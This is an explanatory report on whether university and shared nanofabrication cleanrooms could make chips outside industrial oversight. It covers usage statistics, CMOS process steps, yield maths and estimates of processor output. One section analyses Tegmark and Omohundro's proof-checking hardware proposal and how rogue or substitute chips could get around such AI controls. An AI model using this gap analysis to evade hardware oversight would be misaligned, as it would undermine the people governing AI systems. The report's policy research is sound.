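# University cleanrooms and shared nanofabrication facilities as a source of chips outside industrial oversight

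## Shared cleanrooms, chip-making and the question of oversight

A cleanroom is a laboratory with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a microscopic device. A shared facility is a cleanroom whose tools are open, for a fee, to users from outside the research group or institution that owns them. Physicists, chemists, medical researchers and start-up companies use these facilities to build sensors, lasers, tiny mechanical parts and sometimes electronic chips. Universities and national laboratories own most of them, while commercial factories make nearly all the chips that people buy.

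Some proposals for governing AI would have chip-makers build safety checks into their products or report what they produce. These proposals assume that anyone who wants an advanced chip has to get it from a factory the rules cover. A university cleanroom that can also make a working chip casts some doubt on that assumption. How much doubt depends on both how complex a chip the cleanroom can make and how many copies it can produce.

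### Owners, users and the contrast with a foundry

Institutions share their cleanrooms because the tools are expensive. *So, You Want to Have a Nanofab?* (Liddle, Bowser and colleagues, 2020) prices the tools and support systems of the NanoFab, a shared cleanroom at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at about $56 million. Running the NanoFab cost about $9 million a year, and NIST paid roughly half of that. Fees alone rarely sustain such a facility. The paper describes some that raised their fees, lost users, raised fees again and eventually collapsed.

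So public money covers most of the cost. In *A comparison of the operational models of publicly funded open access nano, research infrastructures*, Anson, Mohr and Kübel (2022) found 86 non-commercial facilities around the world and got full replies from 28. Industry generally took between 10 and 25% of the access time. About half of the facilities offered companies small-series production as well as product development, so a research facility can also make things in batches. But the survey left out centres devoted purely to nanoelectronics, which are the ones most like a chip factory, so it is a weak guide to how many shared facilities could make chips.

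Many of the cleanrooms belong to networks. In 2015 the US National Science Foundation made 16 awards to set up the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI). NNCI describes its sites as research and development facilities, open to academics and to companies doing product and process development. The University of Twente says EuroNanoLab, a European equivalent, includes more than 40 academic centres.

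A foundry is a commercial factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. It sells a process flow, the full ordered list of steps that turns a blank wafer into working chips. A wafer is a thin disc, usually silicon, on which many chips are made side by side. Engineers tune each step to the steps around it, then run the same flow day and night, with robots moving the wafers. Managers judge a foundry by how many wafers it starts and what share of the chips work.

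Liddle and colleagues write that neither measure suits the NanoFab, because its projects have too little in common. Users work with silicon, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, indium phosphide and diamond, among others, and the machines that coat wafers with vaporised material can deposit about 40 substances. NIST accepts less clean air than a leading factory has because losing some devices to dust matters little in research, and looser standards save power and filters. It also decided not to keep a dedicated path through the room for CMOS, the standard way of building digital logic from two complementary kinds of transistor, because foundries already offer CMOS widely and a private line would have been poor value. That decision would partly reassure an overseer worried about chips, but it reflects NIST's budget choices, and another owner could choose differently.

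### Making a simple CMOS chip

University courses show the steps of chip-making most clearly, because they reduce the process to what students can finish. Notre Dame's *Integrated Circuit Fabrication Lab Procedures* (2005) takes a class from bare wafer to tested circuits in 18 numbered steps over one autumn term. Stanford's *EE410 CMOS Process Documents* (2008) covers largely the same process, with six circuit patterns on wafers 100 millimetres across.

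Students begin by measuring how well the wafer conducts and etching small alignment marks into it, so that later patterns land in the right place. They then oxidise the wafer in a furnace at about 1,000 °C, where oxygen reacts with the silicon surface to form silicon dioxide, an insulating glass. Growing Stanford's thick insulating layer, which is about 500 nanometres deep, takes three and a half hours in the furnace.

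Lithography prints the pattern. A user spins a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, onto the wafer in a layer about one micrometre thick and bakes it. A stepper then shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto the resist, one small area at a time, and a developer washes away the parts that the light reached. The stepper in the Stanford course could print lines down to 0.35 micrometres. NIST's electron-beam machines, which draw the pattern without a mask, reach about 10 nanometres, but they are slow. The tools that make the finest lines are therefore not the ones with the highest output, which is one reason to consider how complex a chip these facilities can make separately from how many they can make.

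Etching uses acid or a reactive plasma to remove whatever the resist leaves exposed. The user then strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and repeats the cycle. Notre Dame's process includes nine lithography steps, counting those for the alignment marks and an optional protective layer at the end.

Doping changes how silicon conducts by adding atoms of another element. Phosphorus supplies spare electrons, while boron creates gaps left by missing electrons. CMOS needs two types of transistor side by side, so the students first use phosphorus to create a "well", a doped region that will hold one type. They then heat the wafer to drive the atoms deeper. In later rounds, they dope the two ends of each transistor, using phosphorus for one type and boron for the other.

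Between those rounds the class builds the gates, narrow strips of silicon that turn the transistors beneath them on or off when a voltage is applied. Students grow a fresh, thin oxide, deposit 300 nanometres of silicon on top and etch it into the strips. Once the transistors are finished, they cover them with an insulating film, etch contact holes through it, lay down aluminium and etch the aluminium into wires. The chip has one layer of metal, while a modern commercial process may use more than ten. A final heating improves the contacts, and Notre Dame then schedules three weeks for testing the devices and attaching leads.

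University labs usually send wafers out for ion implantation. Doping of this kind needs an implanter, which fires the atoms into the wafer at high energy. Notre Dame and Stanford both outsourced the step, and Stanford's handout describes it as a commodity service that even large chip companies buy in. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *ECSE-6300 Fab Lab Course Calendar, Spring 2024* (2024) still assigns it to a vendor. NIST's long tool list has no implanter either. An outside firm therefore handles the wafers partway through many university runs, though more for convenience than out of necessity. Stanford planned to bring one implant in-house in 2002, then moved it back outside the following year.

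### Owning the tools without having the process

A list of a facility's furnaces, steppers, etchers and coaters isn't enough to show that the facility can make chips, because the list leaves out the settings, which people find through trial and error. Stanford's handout opens with a log of changes going back to 1994. Staff and students lowered the energy of one implant because the machine was unreliable at the higher setting. They cut a baking temperature from 180 to 110 °C because the hotter bake damaged the resist. They began growing the gate oxide just before the next layer went on, to keep it clean. None of these changes is in the manufacturer's manual. The handout warns that a flawless first run of a new process is "rare, even in the best industrial organizations", and that a mistake caught one or two steps late may be impossible to fix.

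Small failure rates also compound over many steps. If a flow has 100 operations and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 37% of the time.

Sharing equipment causes further problems because residue from one user's work can affect the next user's. Notre Dame told students to run the etching machine empty for ten minutes if the previous user had worked with a different gas, since otherwise their first wafer would etch differently from their second. Liddle and colleagues describe a painful lesson at NIST, where letting users write their own etching recipes made it hard to keep materials and processes apart. Staff responded by introducing standard recipes, reserving particular machines for particular materials and requiring anyone who wanted a different recipe to show that the standard one would not work. Foundries avoid most of these problems because they don't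 let outside users in.

Still, one cleanroom can pass a debugged process flow to another as a document. Stanford's *2015 EE410-LOCOS 0.2µm Poly CMOS Process Run Card* (2015) sets out the course process step by step in 11 pages, including the test wafers that go through alongside the real ones. Another cleanroom would have to adapt the process to its own machines, but it would not have to develop one from scratch. A simple chip therefore still requires some months of skilled work, and a complex one requires much more.

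### Yield, and why size hurts

Even a good flow leaves some chips dead. A die is one chip's area on the wafer, before anyone cuts it out and packages it, and yield is the share of dies that work. The simplest model of it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area.

Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan derive the formula in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*. They assume that a chip has a very large number of components, each with the same very small chance of being faulty. Multiplying the number of components by that chance gives the expected number of faults per chip, which equals A × D. If faults occur independently, the number on any one chip follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare random events, and the chance of having none is the exponential above. The model assumes that a single fault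 makes the chip unusable, but designers can include spare parts so that a chip survives some faults.

Defects reduce yield most for large chips, because a working die must be free of them across its whole area. Doubling the area squares the yield, the fraction of dies that work. If nine in ten small dies work, only about one in three would work at ten times the area, and fewer of the larger dies fit on each wafer.

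The simple formula underestimates the yield of large chips, as engineers had found by 1964. Defects cluster, so several can fall on one die and leave its neighbours intact. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses a common correction, Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c), where a smaller c means tighter clustering. Bogdanov and colleagues put typical values of c between roughly 0.3 and 7, and consider the simple formula good enough when c is above 4 or 5. With the correction, yield still falls as the die grows, but more gently.

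Everything else depends on the defect density, D. *Photonics for Sustainable Computing* (2024) uses 0.1 defects per square centimetre when it compares light-based chips with CMOS ones. There is no equivalent number for shared facilities in general, because D is specific to one process flow in one room, and most projects in a shared facility run their own flows. The figure would probably be worse than a factory's, given the dirtier air and the mixture of materials. Someone who needs one small working chip can tolerate this by making a hundred and throwing away ninety-nine, but that approach is hopeless for someone who needs ten thousand large ones.

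### The proposal that gives the question its point

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose one of the most demanding ways to control AI through hardware. Their processors would run a program only if it carried a valid mathematical proof that it meets a given safety specification, no matter who owned the machine. The program's author, or an AI working for the author, would have to find the proof, which may be very hard. The processor would only have to check it, which takes little computation. They mention a general proof-checker that is 300 lines of code.

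They compare this with the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware itself would enforce the rules. Every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" would have to build in the check, and chip plants would not sell GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, without it. They also describe other controls that such hardware would allow, such as chips that work only in permitted places or that stop when a regulator stops sending digital tokens.

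Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on covering every chip manufacturer. They reason, as security engineers do, that a capable enough adversary may find and exploit any flaw in a system. A manufacturer outside the rule would be such a flaw, because its chips would run any program. They list "rogue GPU creation" among the things that physical security has to prevent, and they would secure the equipment that makes GPUs in the same way. This would be difficult in a shared facility, where the tools serve hundreds of purposes. A lock that stopped chip-making would still have to let people make sensors and lasers with the same etcher. Cleanrooms would hardly be the largest gap when such a regime began, though, because every processor sold before then would also lack the check on what it runs.

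The type of chip also matters a good deal for oversight. An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It has tens of billions of transistors, millions of times as many as a simple controller, which can read a sensor and switch a motor or a lock with only thousands.

The controller matters because the proposal would put proof-checking hardware into drones, DNA synthesisers and locks as well as data centres. Someone who wanted to defeat the check in one such machine might need only a single substitute chip that skips it, so yield would be almost irrelevant. The substitute would still have to get past the machine's other defences, since Tegmark and Omohundro want devices that detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys. Ordinary controllers are also so cheap and plentiful that nobody would bother to make one in a cleanroom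 unless the rule had first locked down the ones on sale. Accelerators pose a different difficulty, because each is a very large and intricate chip and the maker would need many of them. A single accelerator adds almost nothing to the computing power already in the world.

No approval rule of this kind is in force. A university breaks no law by leaving a built-in safety check out of a chip, and an "unsanctioned chip", meaning one whose maker skipped a required approval or check, is still hypothetical. A draft treaty on chip production is also only a proposal so far. Export law applies to these cleanrooms, but it governs who may receive a technology and does not require a chip to check the code it runs.

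## The United States university network: who uses it and how much

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has helped fund nanotechnology laboratories for almost 50 years. From 2004 to 2015 it funded the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure Network (NNIN). The National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI), a network of 16 sites, took over in 2015 and officially ended in August 2025. NNCI (2026) published detailed figures for its last full year, October 2024 to September 2025. Many people used the sites, for a modest number of hours each, but the figures include very little about what they made.

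A site is usually several laboratories under one management. The 16 sites and their partners run 71 facilities with more than 2,200 tools, but many of these could not make a chip. They include a biofilm research centre at the Montana site, a nuclear reactor programme at the North Carolina site, and microscope rooms. The number of facilities with a full set of chip-making tools must therefore be well below 71.

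NSF spent about $165 million on the network over ten years, or roughly $1 million per site per year. Users paid far more, with $56.6 million in fees in the final year alone. Because the federal grant was a small part of the sites' income, a cleanroom can keep running without it. Thirteen sites have continued under no-cost extensions, which give them longer to spend money they already have. NNCI lists the grants to the other three, in Kentucky, Illinois and Texas, as terminated. The Texas cleanroom is still expanding. The state has given it $550 million, which is paying for another 10,000 square feet and for tools that handle 200-millimetre wafers, which have four times the area of those used in the Stanford course.

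NNCI expects the terminations to hamper its collection of statistics, so a facility can gain capacity while it drops out of the published figures.

### Users and their home institutions

NNCI counted 15,263 users in the final year. About three quarters came from the sites' own universities and partners. The other 3,922 were external users, people employed or enrolled elsewhere.

| Home institution | Users | Share of users | Share of hours |
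|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own university or partners | 11,341 | 74.3% | 77.4% |
| Companies | 2,128 | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| Other US universities, colleges and schools | 1,442 | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| US federal and state government | 308 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Foreign institutions | 44 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

More than half of the external users worked for companies. NNCI names 616 small firms, meaning those with fewer than 500 employees, and 210 large ones. In Texas, Applied Novel Devices developed a new kind of silicon power transistor partly in the university's cleanroom, and Nanohmics is working on a $3 sensor chip that would test food for 36 pathogens at once. Magic Leap used the same facility to make master templates for optical parts, which can then be stamped in runs of more than 10,000. A research cleanroom can thus contribute to mass production elsewhere. A single template works well for one optical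 pattern, but it would not be enough for a processor, which needs many different layers, each aligned with the last.

The figure of 44 foreign users covers only people from foreign institutions, because NNCI sorts users by home institution and not by nationality. A French or Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts as a Stanford user. The figure therefore does not show how many foreign nationals handle the equipment, which is what matters in export law. Over the network's ten years, people from about 240 foreign institutions in 55 countries used its sites, and two thirds of those institutions were academic.

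The total of 15,263 is the sum of the site totals, so anyone who worked at two sites is counted twice. NNCI also leaves out facility staff, professors who don't do hands-on work and students taking ordinary university courses. Fifteen of the sites reported 4,022 course enrolments that year. Students in a class that makes working CMOS chips, as Stanford's did, would not be counted as users.

### What an hour measures

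Users logged about 1.2 million hours, an average of 79 hours each, or roughly two working weeks in a year. NNCI counts the time a person spends in the cleanroom, however many machines they use. If the person leaves while a furnace is still running, the site can count the furnace's time instead. Microscopes and most other measuring instruments are outside the cleanroom, and for those the site counts hours of tool use. NNCI gave every site these definitions but did not try to standardise the sites' data.

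The 1.2 million hours are a single total for all of this, so they include a great deal of measurement. Geologists and other earth scientists averaged 100 hours each, more than any group except people in optics and electronics, and NNCI describes their work as mainly characterisation, the study of existing materials. Companies also come to measure things rather than make devices. NNCI's example from Virginia Tech is a study with the Graphene Council, an industry group, of five cut-resistant gloves advertised as containing graphene. Only one of them clearly contained any graphene-family material.

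Users who gave their field as electronics are the closest group to the chip-makers that concern an overseer. They made up 10.7% of users and 17.2% of hours, averaging 127 hours each and about 207,000 hours in total across the network. An average site would have had about 35 hours of electronics work a day, shared among about 100 people with different projects. This probably overstates the time spent on chips, because the category includes single transistors, sensors and testing as well as whole circuits. It could also miss some chip work, since users often choose their own category and a person making circuits might pick "materials".

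Use differs greatly between sites, from 8,926 hours at the quietest to 233,236 at the busiest. External users made up 52% of the people at one site and 12% at another. Across the network, external users spent about 299,000 hours in the year before the pandemic and about 272,000 in the final year, so the growth over that period came from the universities' own researchers. NNCI suggests that cuts in federal research funding during 2025 may have kept some external users away.

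External users pay an average of about $87 an hour and internal users $35, based on total fees divided by hours. Companies account for much of the gap because universities charge them commercial rates. In *Financial and Operational Survey of 12 Major University Nanofabrication Facilities*, Grimard and Jones (2013) compared prices for eight hours on an electron-beam writer plus four cleanroom visits. The median was $971 for academics and $4,080 for non-academic users. These prices date from 2011 but give a fair idea of the markup.

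At the average external rate, 500 hours would cost about $43,000. A company would pay more than the average, and wages and materials would be extra, but the fees alone would be unlikely to stop a funded group from trying to make a prototype. Finding enough machine time and skilled people would be harder than paying the fees.

### Open access and work done by staff

Each site has agreed to provide open access to its tools and its staff's expertise, "with as minimal a burden as possible". Beyond that, the sites set their own procedures for recruiting, admitting, training and billing users. The agreement creates a presumption against extra paperwork, though everyone must still follow the law and users must accept the facility's terms. Requiring every newcomer to explain what each circuit was for would conflict with what NSF had been paying these sites to do.

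How much the staff see of a user's work depends partly on whether the user comes in person. On-site users train on the machines and then operate them, while remote users hire the staff to do the processing or measurement. Remote work gives the facility a better view, even though the client need never visit, because its own employees carry out the steps and need instructions for each one. NNCI generally counts one remote user for each piece of work, however many people at the client are involved.

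On-site users can work when no facility staff are present. Grimard and Jones found that 11 of the 12 university laboratories they surveyed stayed open 24 hours a day, seven days a week, while the median laboratory had staff on duty for 60 of the week's 168 hours. At NIST, by contrast, Liddle and colleagues report that one or two staff members cover the evening shift, and that after midnight, when no staff are on duty, users may work only in pairs. A second user is no substitute for an inspector, particularly if both users work for the same company.

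NNCI's annual report includes another 139 companies without naming them, because their contracts with a site require anonymity. Some may also be among the 826 named companies through work at a different site, so adding the two figures could count them twice. Each site knows who its anonymous companies are, since it has contracts with them and bills them. An agency with the legal power to demand records could presumably get the names from the university.

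Companies have an ordinary commercial reason for such secrecy, since a competitor could learn something from the fact that a firm had started using a particular cleanroom. Anonymity does not suggest that a company is making chips, because so much of the network's work is measurement. But it does prevent an outside researcher from using the published list to find every chip start-up in the network. The named companies present much the same problem, because the list does not show what they built.

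Use of several sites is harder to track. About 50 companies, agencies and other non-academic bodies worked at more than one NNCI site in the final year, and NNCI cannot tell whether they used the same people or worked on the same project at each. A company could in principle print its patterns at one university and etch them at another, so that each university saw only part of the work. Splitting the work this way risks contamination and requires time to match the two sets of machines, so a company with nothing to hide would usually prefer to stay at one site unless it needed a tool that site lacked.

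### Why the records contain hours and not wafers

These figures don't include the number of wafers the network processed or the share of chips that worked. A foundry would have daily figures for both, but these measures suit a research cleanroom poorly because its projects vary so much. Liddle and colleagues report that NIST's NanoFab supported 340 users on 198 projects in the year to August 2018, fewer than two people per project.

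Yield is a useful measure when a factory makes many copies of one design and has a test that each copy must pass. A doctoral student may make a single device to find out whether an idea works, and learn a good deal even if it doesn't. Wafer starts are also a poor measure, because a user who puts a silicon wafer through 50 steps and one who deposits a single film on a sample would each count as one start.

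Hours do not convert into wafers either. A furnace treats a whole batch at a time, while many etching machines take one wafer, so an hour on each can produce quite different amounts of output. Liddle and colleagues point out that production-line operators know in advance how long each step will take, but users of a research cleanroom rarely do. Much of the machine time goes on trials, repeats and failed recipes.

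Facilities keep careful records of tool time, mostly because they charge for it. NIST sets its hourly price for a tool by dividing the yearly cost of staff time, servicing and supplies by 2,250 hours (nine hours a day for 250 days). It then lowers the price of some expensive machines that many users need. The NanoFab's own software, NEMO, lists the authorised users of every major tool and logs use by tool, project and person. Interlocks stop the main machines from running until an authorised user logs in. NIST gives the software to other laboratories for free.

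An overseer with access to such a log could learn who used the electron-beam writer, for how long, and on which project. That would be valuable, but the overseer could not tell from the hours of use whether the pattern was a lens or a logic circuit, or how many working copies were made.

A survey by Grimard and Jones suggests that NIST is typical in this. The two, from the University of Michigan, visited 12 major university facilities, including those at MIT, Cornell, Stanford and Berkeley. They collected more than 120 measures in eight groups: facilities, cost recovery, expenses, laboratory use, tool costs, the cost of research, demographics and policies. The median laboratory had 120 major tools, 508 users and 121,000 hours of use a year. They published only a sample of their data, which has no wafer counts or yields, and none of the eight groups covers output.

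The closest figure to a measure of output is the estimated cost of making a pressure sensor, which ranged from $2,300 to $6,600. A Stanford study reportedly disagreed with these estimates. A common measure of chip output is a long way off if a dozen well-run laboratories cannot agree on the cost of making one simple device.

The survey was meant to help managers judge whether their fees and staffing were reasonable. A wafer count would not have helped much with that, so its absence is no sign that universities are hiding production. But it does mean that a law requiring cleanrooms to report chip output could not rely on the statistics they already compile. Users would have to declare what they were making, or staff would have to inspect it. The law would also have to define "chip" in a way that excluded the thousands of sensors, lasers and test structures made with the same tools.

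### The successor programme

NSF announced on 13 February 2026 that the National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI) would replace NNCI, according to National Law Review. NSF plans to spend up to $100 million on as many as 16 sites over five years. Its call for proposals, *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)*, gives a range of 8 to 16 awards and $60 million to $100 million in total. Each site could receive between $500,000 and $2 million a year, so the new network would be about as large as the old one.

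Sites may not use NQNI money to build, buy, maintain or repair equipment. It will mainly pay for staff who recruit and train outside users. NQNI would therefore do more to give people access to advanced tools than to improve the tools, although universities can apply to other NSF programmes for equipment funding.

The access terms are stronger than NNCI's general promise. External academics must pay the same fees as the university's own researchers, and sites should look for ways to lower the barriers for start-ups and small businesses. Each site should publish its tools, prices and application procedure on a public website that requires no account. It must also be open to researchers with "any research project of merit" and accept the risks of unusual processes and materials. NSF wants sites to prioritize hands-on work over remote use, so more visitors would operate the machines themselves.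 The research directions it hopes to support include energy-efficient circuits, including hardware for AI.

Security gets much less attention. The call has no clause on screening users, nationality or export controls, and NSF applies its standard award conditions. Export law would still bind every site, as it does now. Applicants must also explain how they will accept projects, so a university could propose its own checks. But NSF's own test is scientific merit, which a new AI processor might easily pass. The measures of success are publications, data sets, new techniques, students trained and use of the facility, so the new network would have no more reason than the old one to count wafers.

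Proposals were due on 14 May 2026. By early December NSF had apparently not announced any awards, and the old sites were still running on what remained of their grants. Virginia Tech's site has been moving staff into other jobs as its money runs out, and its outreach coordinator has left. A long funding gap would probably reduce services for outside users before it affected the cleanrooms, since the universities need those for their own research.

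### Partner networks abroad

Other countries also run cleanrooms this way. In December 2024 the director of NNCI's coordinating office began talks with the Australian National Fabrication Facility and EuroNanoLab, the European network. Canada's CMC Microsystems and Japan's Advanced Research Infrastructure for Materials and Nanotechnology joined them, and in 2025 the five formed a consortium called Global Nanolab. CMC Microsystems' *MNT World Organizations* describes annual workshops with similar bodies in Europe, Australia and Asia, so some of these contacts predate the consortium.

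Global Nanolab has gathered its members' online training materials in one place and put their specialists in etching, lithography and deposition in touch with each other. It has no cleanrooms and does not decide who may use its members' cleanrooms. Sharing this knowledge may matter because much of chip-making depends on settings that people find by trial and error. Most of the specialists' exchanges will be routine advice on keeping machines working, but a long process flow also needs routine work to be done well.

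EuroNanoLab is modelled on the American NNIN, according to CNR-IMM's *EuroNanoLab*. Its members charge fees and admit both academic and industrial users, according to IMB-CNM, a Spanish microelectronics institute. University of Twente's *NanoLabNL key partner in new initiative EuroNanoLab* describes the consortium in its early days, when it had 26 academic cleanrooms, against more than 40 today, worth €1.5 billion in all. Twente also estimated that Europe had at least 70 large or medium-sized university nanofabrication centres, so a regulator who started from the membership list would probably miss many of them.

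## Silicon chips made on university lines

Several universities have described their CMOS lines in enough detail to give a rough idea of which cleanrooms make complete circuits. NNCI's records of hours don't show this. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), in New York State, and the University of California, Berkeley have the longest published records. Students at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) have announced a CMOS run that outsiders could join, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University offers CMOS fabrication as a service.

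The easiest way to date a line's technology is by its shortest transistor gate. Industry reached 3 micrometres in about 1977, 1.5 in 1981, 1 in the mid-1980s and 0.18 in 1999. By that measure, the processes RIT and Berkeley have published are equivalent to industry's from about 1980. Shanghai has tools for much finer work but doesn't give the size of its transistors. None of the four universities appears to have published a yield for finished chips, so any estimate of how many they could make has to assume a yield.

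### Rochester's student factory

RIT's cleanroom dates from 1986 and exists mainly for teaching. Hirschman and Blondell (2012) list an ion implanter among its tools, so RIT can dope its own wafers, and no supplier has to see them partway through fabrication. Notre Dame and Stanford sent their wafers to an outside firm for doping.

*A student-run IC factory at RIT* (Gardner, Conners and colleagues, 1989) describes a small factory that shared the room with classes and research projects. Paid student operators started about one lot, a batch of wafers processed together, each week. By 1995 the factory had a staff of about 20 students, and its customers included other universities and a few companies, according to *Improving manufacturing performance at the Rochester Institute of Technology integrated circuit factory* (Fuller and Hirschman, 1995). Most of the products were CMOS circuits. The students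 had about five lots, or 50 wafers, in progress at any time, took about a month to process each lot and finished about 50 lots a year. At ten wafers a lot, that is roughly 500 wafers a year, which a large commercial factory would start in less than a day.

The most complex RIT circuit with a published result is a gate array, a chip with rows of identical transistors that can be made into different circuits by changing only the wiring. *Design and manufacture of a 2K transistor p-well CMOS gate array* (Fuller and Kraaijenvanger, 1995) reports working devices with 2,000 transistors each, slightly fewer than in Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971. Fifth-year students built the transistors, and first-year students then took about a week to add the contacts and two layers of metal for their own designs. An inspector who examined the wafers before that week could not have determined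 what the chips were for.

RIT has since offered a finer process, which it describes as 2-micrometre CMOS with two layers of aluminium and an optional 1.5-micrometre gate. The process is less dense than that label implies, because designers draw their circuits to rules that normally give a 4-micrometre gate, and a later step shrinks only the gate to 2 micrometres. The contacts between layers stay 4 micrometres wide. The transistors are therefore about as short as those of 1980, but further apart.

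The line has not moved steadily towards smaller transistors either. In January 2014, *Notes on RIT CMOS Processes, Testing and Design* (Fuller, 2014) reported that RIT was phasing out an earlier 2-micrometre process, teaching circuit design with a 1-micrometre process instead, and using a 0.5-micrometre one for test structures and for developing new technology. The page describing the current 2-micrometre process uses the laboratory's newer name, so RIT seems to have returned to the larger size for at least some of its work. A teaching laboratory may well prefer a process that students can finish to a more advanced one.

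The laboratory is still in use. RIT's *Short Courses* advertised five-day classes for December 2025 and March 2026, at $1,900 a person, in which participants have their own designs made on 150-millimetre wafers. The classes use only one type of transistor and four patterned layers. RIT has marked the page describing its 2-micrometre CMOS process as no longer current, so the process may no longer run in that form.

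### Berkeley's monthly check on its machines

Berkeley ran a CMOS process partly to check whether its equipment was working. Rodriguez (1994), in *Electrical Testing of a CMOS Baseline Process*, explains that the shared laboratory's users had a wide range of needs and recipes, so it needed some independent control on the process. Staff therefore repeated a standard process, called a baseline, every month and measured the resulting transistors to detect any drift from the previous month.

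The baseline used wafers 100 millimetres across, two layers of metal and gates as short as 2 micrometres, the shortest it could make reliably. Rodriguez designed its test chip, which consisted mostly of simple structures, such as long thin wires to detect breaks and interlocking combs to detect short circuits. Engineers use these structures because a complicated product chip is almost useless for finding which step went wrong. The test chip also had room for users' own devices.

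Other researchers had already made working CMOS circuits in the same laboratory. Holland (1991), in *Properties of CMOS Devices and Circuits Fabricated on High-Resistivity, Detector-Grade Silicon*, wanted to put amplifiers on the same piece of silicon as a radiation detector, which requires an unusual grade of silicon. The process had 12 patterned layers, with smallest features of 3 micrometres. It produced working amplifiers and a 51-stage ring oscillator, a loop of switches that keeps flipping between on and off. Engineers often make a ring oscillator first because its speed shows how good the transistors are. Holland judged the results comparable to those expected from a foundry. This is good evidence for the quality of individual transistors at Berkeley, but the ring needs only about a hundred of them, while a processor needs tens of thousands that all work at once.

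Berkeley's teaching process is simpler. It makes NMOS circuits, which use only one of the two transistor types in CMOS and consume more power. *Lab Report 1* (Hui, Aggarwal and Hsieh, 2025) shows that the course ran in autumn 2025. The students' project summary, *nmos fabrication*, lists nine steps that produced transistors, ring oscillators and some tiny mechanical parts on one wafer. NMOS is old but capable enough that Intel used it to make the original 8086 processor.

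The shared laboratory opened in 1983, according to CITRIS's *Smaller Keeps Getting Bigger*, and later moved to a new building and became the Marvell NanoLab. CITRIS, the University of California institute that houses it, says more than 500 academic and industrial researchers use it. The laboratory is clearly active, but that doesn't show that its staff still run the monthly CMOS baseline.

### Chicago's shuttle and Shanghai's service

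A multi-project wafer, or shuttle, carries designs from several groups so that they share the cost of one run. UIC's *New student club launches ambitious semiconductor manufacturing project* describes a plan for undergraduates to manage and make such wafers. Each 100-millimetre wafer has room for about 100 dies, and each die can hold hundreds of devices. The club hoped to complete two runs a year. It offered the first run free to its partners, which included the University of Maryland and the City Colleges of Chicago.

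That first run was for mechanical devices with a single layer of silicon. UIC set a deadline of 7 April 2025 for designs and expected to finish the wafers by 9 May. A CMOS run was to follow in the autumn, but UIC's schedule lists every date for it as "TBD", and there is no clear sign that it took place. UIC has not published a gate length or number of metal layers for the CMOS run. For now, the shuttle tells us more about how a university might accept outside designs than about what it can make. A club that collects files from several institutions and fabricates them on one wafer acts as a very small foundry, and its student managers would be the only people who handled every design.

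Shanghai Jiao Tong University has much better equipment than the other three appear to use for CMOS. Its *CMOS Process* offers custom chips with two metal layers, made on 4- to 8-inch (100 to 200 millimetre) wafers, and includes a picture of a test wafer with CMOS devices and circuits. Its *Platform Overview* lists pilot lines for 6- and 8-inch wafers, an ion implanter and a stepper that can print 0.15-micrometre lines. Industry was making chips with features of about that size around 2000.

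The Shanghai service probably makes its full CMOS circuits at a coarser size than the stepper allows. Besides fine patterning, chips with 0.15-micrometre transistors need very shallow doping, a gate oxide only a few nanometres thick and enough wiring to connect the much larger number of transistors that fit on each die. Commercial chips of that generation typically had about six layers of metal, while the Shanghai service offers two. The university also helps users develop individual parts of more modern processes, such as better insulation between transistors, but these parts alone do not make up a complete process.

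The platform's users have included 95 industrial enterprises and 53 Chinese universities, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Platform History*. Between 2020 and 2024 the university added a cleanroom of nearly 1,200 square metres, about twice the size of the original. An overseer would have more reason to watch this line than the American ones because of its wafer size, tools and continuing growth.

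| Line | Shortest CMOS gate | Wafer | Metal layers | Time per run | CMOS circuits reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIT | 2 µm (1.5 µm optional) | 150 mm | 2 | About a month in 1995 | Gate array with 2,000 transistors, on an older process |
| Berkeley | 2 µm in 1994 | 100 mm | 2 | Unpublished; one run started each month | Ring oscillator and amplifiers, at 3 µm |
| Illinois Chicago | Unpublished | 100 mm | Unpublished | About a month planned for mechanical devices | None |
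| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Unpublished; the stepper prints 0.15 µm | 100 to 200 mm | 2 | Unpublished | Test wafer with devices and circuits |

### How many simple processors one batch could give

RIT's and Berkeley's published processes have shorter gates than Intel's 8086 of 1978, a complete processor with about 29,000 transistors on a die of roughly 33 square millimetres. The 8086's gates were about 3 micrometres long.

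A wafer 150 millimetres across has an area of 17,671 square millimetres, equal to the area of 535 such dies. The round edge cuts through some of them, and the usual correction leaves about 477 whole ones. How many of those work depends on the density of defects. The numbers below come from the simple yield formula and use assumed defect densities, because no published figures exist for these lines.

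| Assumed defects per cm² | Share of dies that work | Working dies, 100 mm wafer | Working dies, 150 mm wafer | Working dies, 200 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 143 | 343 | 629 |
| 5 | 19% | 38 | 92 | 168 |
| 10 | 4% | 7 | 18 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | About 1 |

One good batch of ten 150-millimetre wafers would therefore give about 920 working processors at 5 defects per square centimetre and about 3,430 at 1 defect. A line that processed 500 wafers a year, as RIT's students once did, could make between 46,000 and 171,000 processors a year if it used every wafer for this chip. A single batch would be easy to fit in among the others, though no university would give up its whole teaching and research programme to reach that annual output.

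The estimate depends heavily on the assumed defect density. Raising it from 5 to 20 defects per square centimetre cuts the expected output of a ten-wafer lot from about 920 chips to six or seven. If defects cluster, a few more chips would survive than the simple formula predicts, but a poor line could still lose nearly all of them.

The die area is also uncertain. RIT's wide contacts and spacing might make an 8086 larger than Intel's, although RIT's second metal layer would save some room. If the die grew to 50 square millimetres, a 150-millimetre wafer with 5 defects per square centimetre would give about 25 working chips instead of 92.

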